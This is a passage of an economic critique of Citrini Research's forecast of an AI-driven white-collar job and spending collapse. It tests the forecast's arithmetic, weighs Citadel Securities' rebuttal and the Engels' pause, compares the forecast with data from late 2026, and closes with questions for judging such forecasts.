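Citrini Research illustrates the layoffs with a product manager who lost a job paying $180,000 a year, searched for work for six months and now makes $45,000 driving for Uber. She has lost 75 percent of her pay, three times the long-run loss in the Pennsylvania study of displaced workers. Citrini asks readers to multiply her case by "a few hundred thousand workers". For 300,000 workers, the lost pay is about $40 billion a year, or 0.1 percent of GDP. Pay cuts like hers can hurt particular neighborhoods and employers, but it would take millions of them to cause a national slump.

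### Half of the jobs and three quarters of the spending

According to Citrini Research, white-collar workers hold 50 percent of jobs and account for about 75 percent of discretionary spending (purchases people can put off or skip). It gives no source for either figure.

The estimate of half of all jobs is reasonable. In the BLS household survey, managers and professionals hold a little over 40 percent of jobs, and office support staff hold about another 10 percent.

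The forecast's estimate that white-collar workers account for 75 percent of discretionary spending is probably too high. It leaves 25 percent for everyone else, including retirees. Households headed by someone 65 or older account for about a fifth of all spending in the BLS spending survey, and most people that age no longer work. If these households also account for a fifth of discretionary spending, the blue-collar and service workers who hold half of all jobs would be left with little more than 5 percent.

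Citrini next claims that a 2 percent fall in white-collar employment lowers discretionary spending by 3 to 4 percent. This doesn't follow from the first two figures. If white-collar workers account for 75 percent of discretionary spending, 2 percent of them account for 1.5 percent of it. Even if the workers who lost their jobs stopped all discretionary spending, the total would fall by at most half the claimed amount.

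In practice people cut back much less than that. In the British study, the third of job losers who lost about 90 percent of their income cut their total spending by 26 percent. If they cut discretionary purchases twice as deeply, the national fall would be about 0.8 percent.

Citrini attributes the forecast drop in spending to layoffs among the highest earners, who it says do more than half of all consumer spending. The evidence better fits a share between 25 and 40 percent, but even if the share were half, the layoffs would not cause a drop as large as the forecast. A 2 percent fall in white-collar employment is about 1.65 million jobs, equal to a tenth of the jobs held by the top tenth of earners. If all those layoffs came from that group and each affected household cut its spending in half, total spending would fall by 2.5 percent.

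People who still have jobs would have to account for the rest of the 3 to 4 percent fall in discretionary spending. Suppose discretionary purchases are a third of consumer spending, or about $7.4 trillion a year. If laid-off workers account for 0.8 points of the fall, everyone else has to cut about $160 billion to $240 billion, or roughly $1,000 to $1,500 per employed American. That is possible, since the scenario describes employed professionals as "spending like they might be next". But the evidence that fear of AI makes people save more is weak, and the scenario presents the fall as if layoffs alone explained it.

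Citrini's forecast is more plausible on timing. In its scenario, well-paid workers live on savings for two or three quarters before they cut spending, so the problem shows up late in official data. That agrees with the research on savings and severance pay.

### Where the saved pay goes

In Citrini Research's scenario, one company used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI. It now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. Citrini Research uses this example to explain why AI sales keep growing in a recession, since a company can buy more AI while spending less overall.

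The example also shows what the scenario leaves out. The company saves $30 million in pay and spends $15 million of it on AI, so it has another $15 million to keep as profit or pass on to customers. With the middle assumptions of the running example, its former workers spend about $9 million less on US output. AI suppliers return about $4.5 million of what they receive. The result then depends on the remaining $15 million:

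| Use of the remaining $15 million | Returns as US demand | Net first-round effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lower prices | $9 million | About +$4 million |
| Profit | $2.6 million | About −$2 million |

Prices fall throughout the scenario. A large company gets a 30 percent discount on its software, delivery apps lose most of their fees, and the commission for a home buyer's agent drops from 2.5 or 3 percent to less than 1 percent, which saves at least $6,000 on a $400,000 home. The memo counts these changes as losses for the software companies, delivery apps and real estate agents, but leaves out what their customers can buy with the savings.

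### Citadel Securities' reply

Two days after the scenario appeared, Flight (2026) replied for the trading firm Citadel Securities in *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral doomsday AI essay*, the reply began with data showing that online job ads for software engineers were up 11 percent from a year earlier, and a survey showing that daily use of AI at work was "unexpectedly stable".

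The increase in job ads was fair evidence against the view that the collapse had begun in February 2026, and later studies found no widespread displacement through mid-2026 either. It was weaker evidence about 2027. It also didn't show who got the jobs, and employment of young workers in exposed occupations kept falling behind.

Flight also argued that new technology usually spreads along an S-curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again. AI may improve itself quickly, but companies still have to rebuild their work around it. This is a good reason to doubt that layoffs would keep speeding up, but it doesn't rule out a few very bad years in the middle. Suppose automation eventually eliminates 20 million jobs, and goes from 10 to 90 percent of that total in six years. On a standard S-curve, about 3.6 million jobs would disappear in the fastest year, not far below the number in the smaller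 version of the example.

Computing costs could also slow the process. Replacing office workers on a large scale would take far more computing power than companies use now, which would raise the price of computing. Companies would stop automating a task once AI cost more than a person doing it. The larger the initial cost difference, the longer that would take. Citrini Research compares a $180,000 product manager with an AI agent that costs $200 a month, or $2,400 a year. At those prices, AI would have to become 75 times as expensive to cost as much as the manager. In the running example, employers pay AI suppliers $20,000 for each $80,000 job, so AI would only have to become four times as expensive.

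Citadel also pointed out that higher productivity lowers prices, which lets people buy more, and raises profits, which owners reinvest, distribute, spend or pay in tax. It argued that demand would slump as Citrini described only if workers' income collapsed and owners spent none of their profits.

The first half of that argument is right, and Citrini should have counted those offsets, but the second half is much too strong. Demand falls whenever the recipients of the money that employers save spend less of it than the workers would have. In the high case of the running example, automation removes only about 2.5 percent of all employment income, and 17.5 cents of each dollar that employers save returns as US demand, yet demand still falls by $100 billion in the first round.

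Citadel's last point concerned Keynes's 1930 prediction that productivity would bring a 15-hour workweek. Productivity rose, but people wanted more and better things and kept working. That is good evidence that people's wants are hard to exhaust, but it doesn't show that a laid-off bookkeeper could pay for what she wants without a paycheck.

### What the accounts rule out

Citadel also accused Citrini of ignoring basic accounting, much as Albrecht did. The accounting identity does rule out one version of "Ghost GDP", in which machines produce more and more output that nobody buys.

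Unsold goods held in inventory would still count as output for a while. But most of the work that AI takes over in the scenario is services, such as customer support and tax preparation, which can't be stored and mostly don't enter GDP if nobody pays for them.

But the identity allows for an ordinary slump, in which output, spending and income all fall together. It also allows for a fall in consumer spending that is offset by higher investment or exports.

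Most of Citrini Research's timeline passes this test. GDP grows in 2026 while companies build data centers, and it falls once consumers cut back. The contradiction comes in the description of 2028, after a long recession, where Citrini writes that "the output is still there" but no longer passes through households. If customers have stopped buying and nobody has replaced them, much of that output is no longer being produced. It is more plausible that the economy could still produce it.

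The scenario's tax figures have a related problem. Federal receipts run 12 percent below official forecasts. A fall in the labor share from 56 to 46 percent cuts workers' share of income by 18 percent. Taxes on wages bring in a little under two thirds of federal revenue, so receipts would fall by about 11 percent if profits brought in no extra tax. Profits would bring in some, so the rest of the shortfall has to come from the recession, which is possible only if output has fallen.

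### When wages lag for decades

Some critics of the scenario thought a slower version was plausible. Lichtenberg reports that the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky raised the "Engels' pause" with Robert Armstrong of the *Financial Times*. The economist Robert Allen named the pause after Friedrich Engels, who observed that British wages stagnated during the early Industrial Revolution while output per person grew. Allen estimates that from 1780 to 1840, output per worker rose by 46 percent and real wages by only 12 percent.

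Allen told Armstrong that the United States and Britain have been in another such pause since the early 1970s. *The record gap between corporate profits and worker pay* (Ma, 2026) reports figures from the accounting firm KPMG that fit this view, with US corporate profits rising from 8 percent of GDP in 1982 to 15.85 percent. Other measures of profit are lower but also show a large increase.

The pause is a serious objection to the claim that productivity gains reach workers within a few years, since the gains could take a person's entire career to arrive. But it is weak evidence that demand will collapse, because British output kept growing throughout. In the United States, consumer spending has risen as a share of GDP since the early 1970s.

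The fall is also much faster in Citrini's scenario, where the labor share drops by almost a fifth in four years. On Allen's figures, British wages took 60 years to fall by almost a quarter relative to output. Investors and governments would have very little time to adjust, rather than the decades they had in Britain.

### The scenario's autumn 2026

Citrini included several claims about late 2026, which make an early test possible.

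| | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Job openings | Below 5.5 million in October, with about 1.7 unemployed people per opening | About one unemployed person per opening in June, and 6.9 million unemployed in November |
| Share prices | S&P 500 close to 8,000 by October | High, at about 40 times earnings in Bivens's calculation |
| Real wages | Falling for most of the year | Hourly pay and benefits grew at a 2.6% annual rate in the second quarter, and consumer prices rose 3.8% in the year to October |
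| GDP before inflation | Growing at mid-to-high single-digit rates | Grew at a 5.6% annual rate in the third quarter, by the first estimate |
| Productivity | Growing at the fastest rates since the 1950s | Grew at annual rates of 1.4% in the second quarter and 3.6% in the third |

GDP growth is close to the scenario's, and pay seems to have fallen behind prices. But a forecaster who expected no AI crisis could have predicted both. High oil prices were an important reason that pay fell behind, and strong growth fits Citadel's view at least as well as Citrini's. High share prices also fit both views.

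Job market data distinguish them better, and on jobs Citrini was too pessimistic. Its two figures for October imply about 9 million unemployed people, over 2 million more than the actual number in November. Employers had mostly slowed hiring, whereas the scenario describes a wave of layoffs. Productivity growth was good but far from a record.

Actual interest rates are also moving in the opposite direction from the scenario. In Citrini's scenario, investors start to expect weaker consumption in late 2026, and the 10-year government bond yield falls from 4.3 to 3.2 percent over four months. The Fed was still worried about inflation in September and raised its rate.

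These misses are evidence against Citrini's timing, but they don't show whether its loop could start later, because the scenario's recession doesn't begin until 2027.

### Questions to ask about any such forecast

1. **How many people lose their jobs, at what pay and over how many years?** Converting the unemployment rate into people and dollars shows whether it fits the claimed fall in the labor share.
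2. **Which labor share is it?** Ten points of nonfarm business output is about $800 billion a year less than ten points of GDP.
3. **Could the displaced workers cut their spending by that much?** Citrini's 3 to 4 percent is at least twice what the workers in question were spending, by its own figures.
4. **Who receives the saved pay, and what do they buy?** The answer should include customers who pay lower prices. It should also not assume that owners spend everything.
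5. **Do output and total spending move together?** If output grows while consumers buy less, the forecast should name the other buyers.
6. **What would slow the process down?** New jobs, scarce computing power, lower interest rates and government benefits could each do so. A forecast of an endless loop has to explain why all of them fail.
7. **Which early results would be different if the forecast were wrong?** Fast GDP growth in 2026 fits both Citrini's view and Citadel's. A sharp fall in job openings would have been much better evidence for Citrini.
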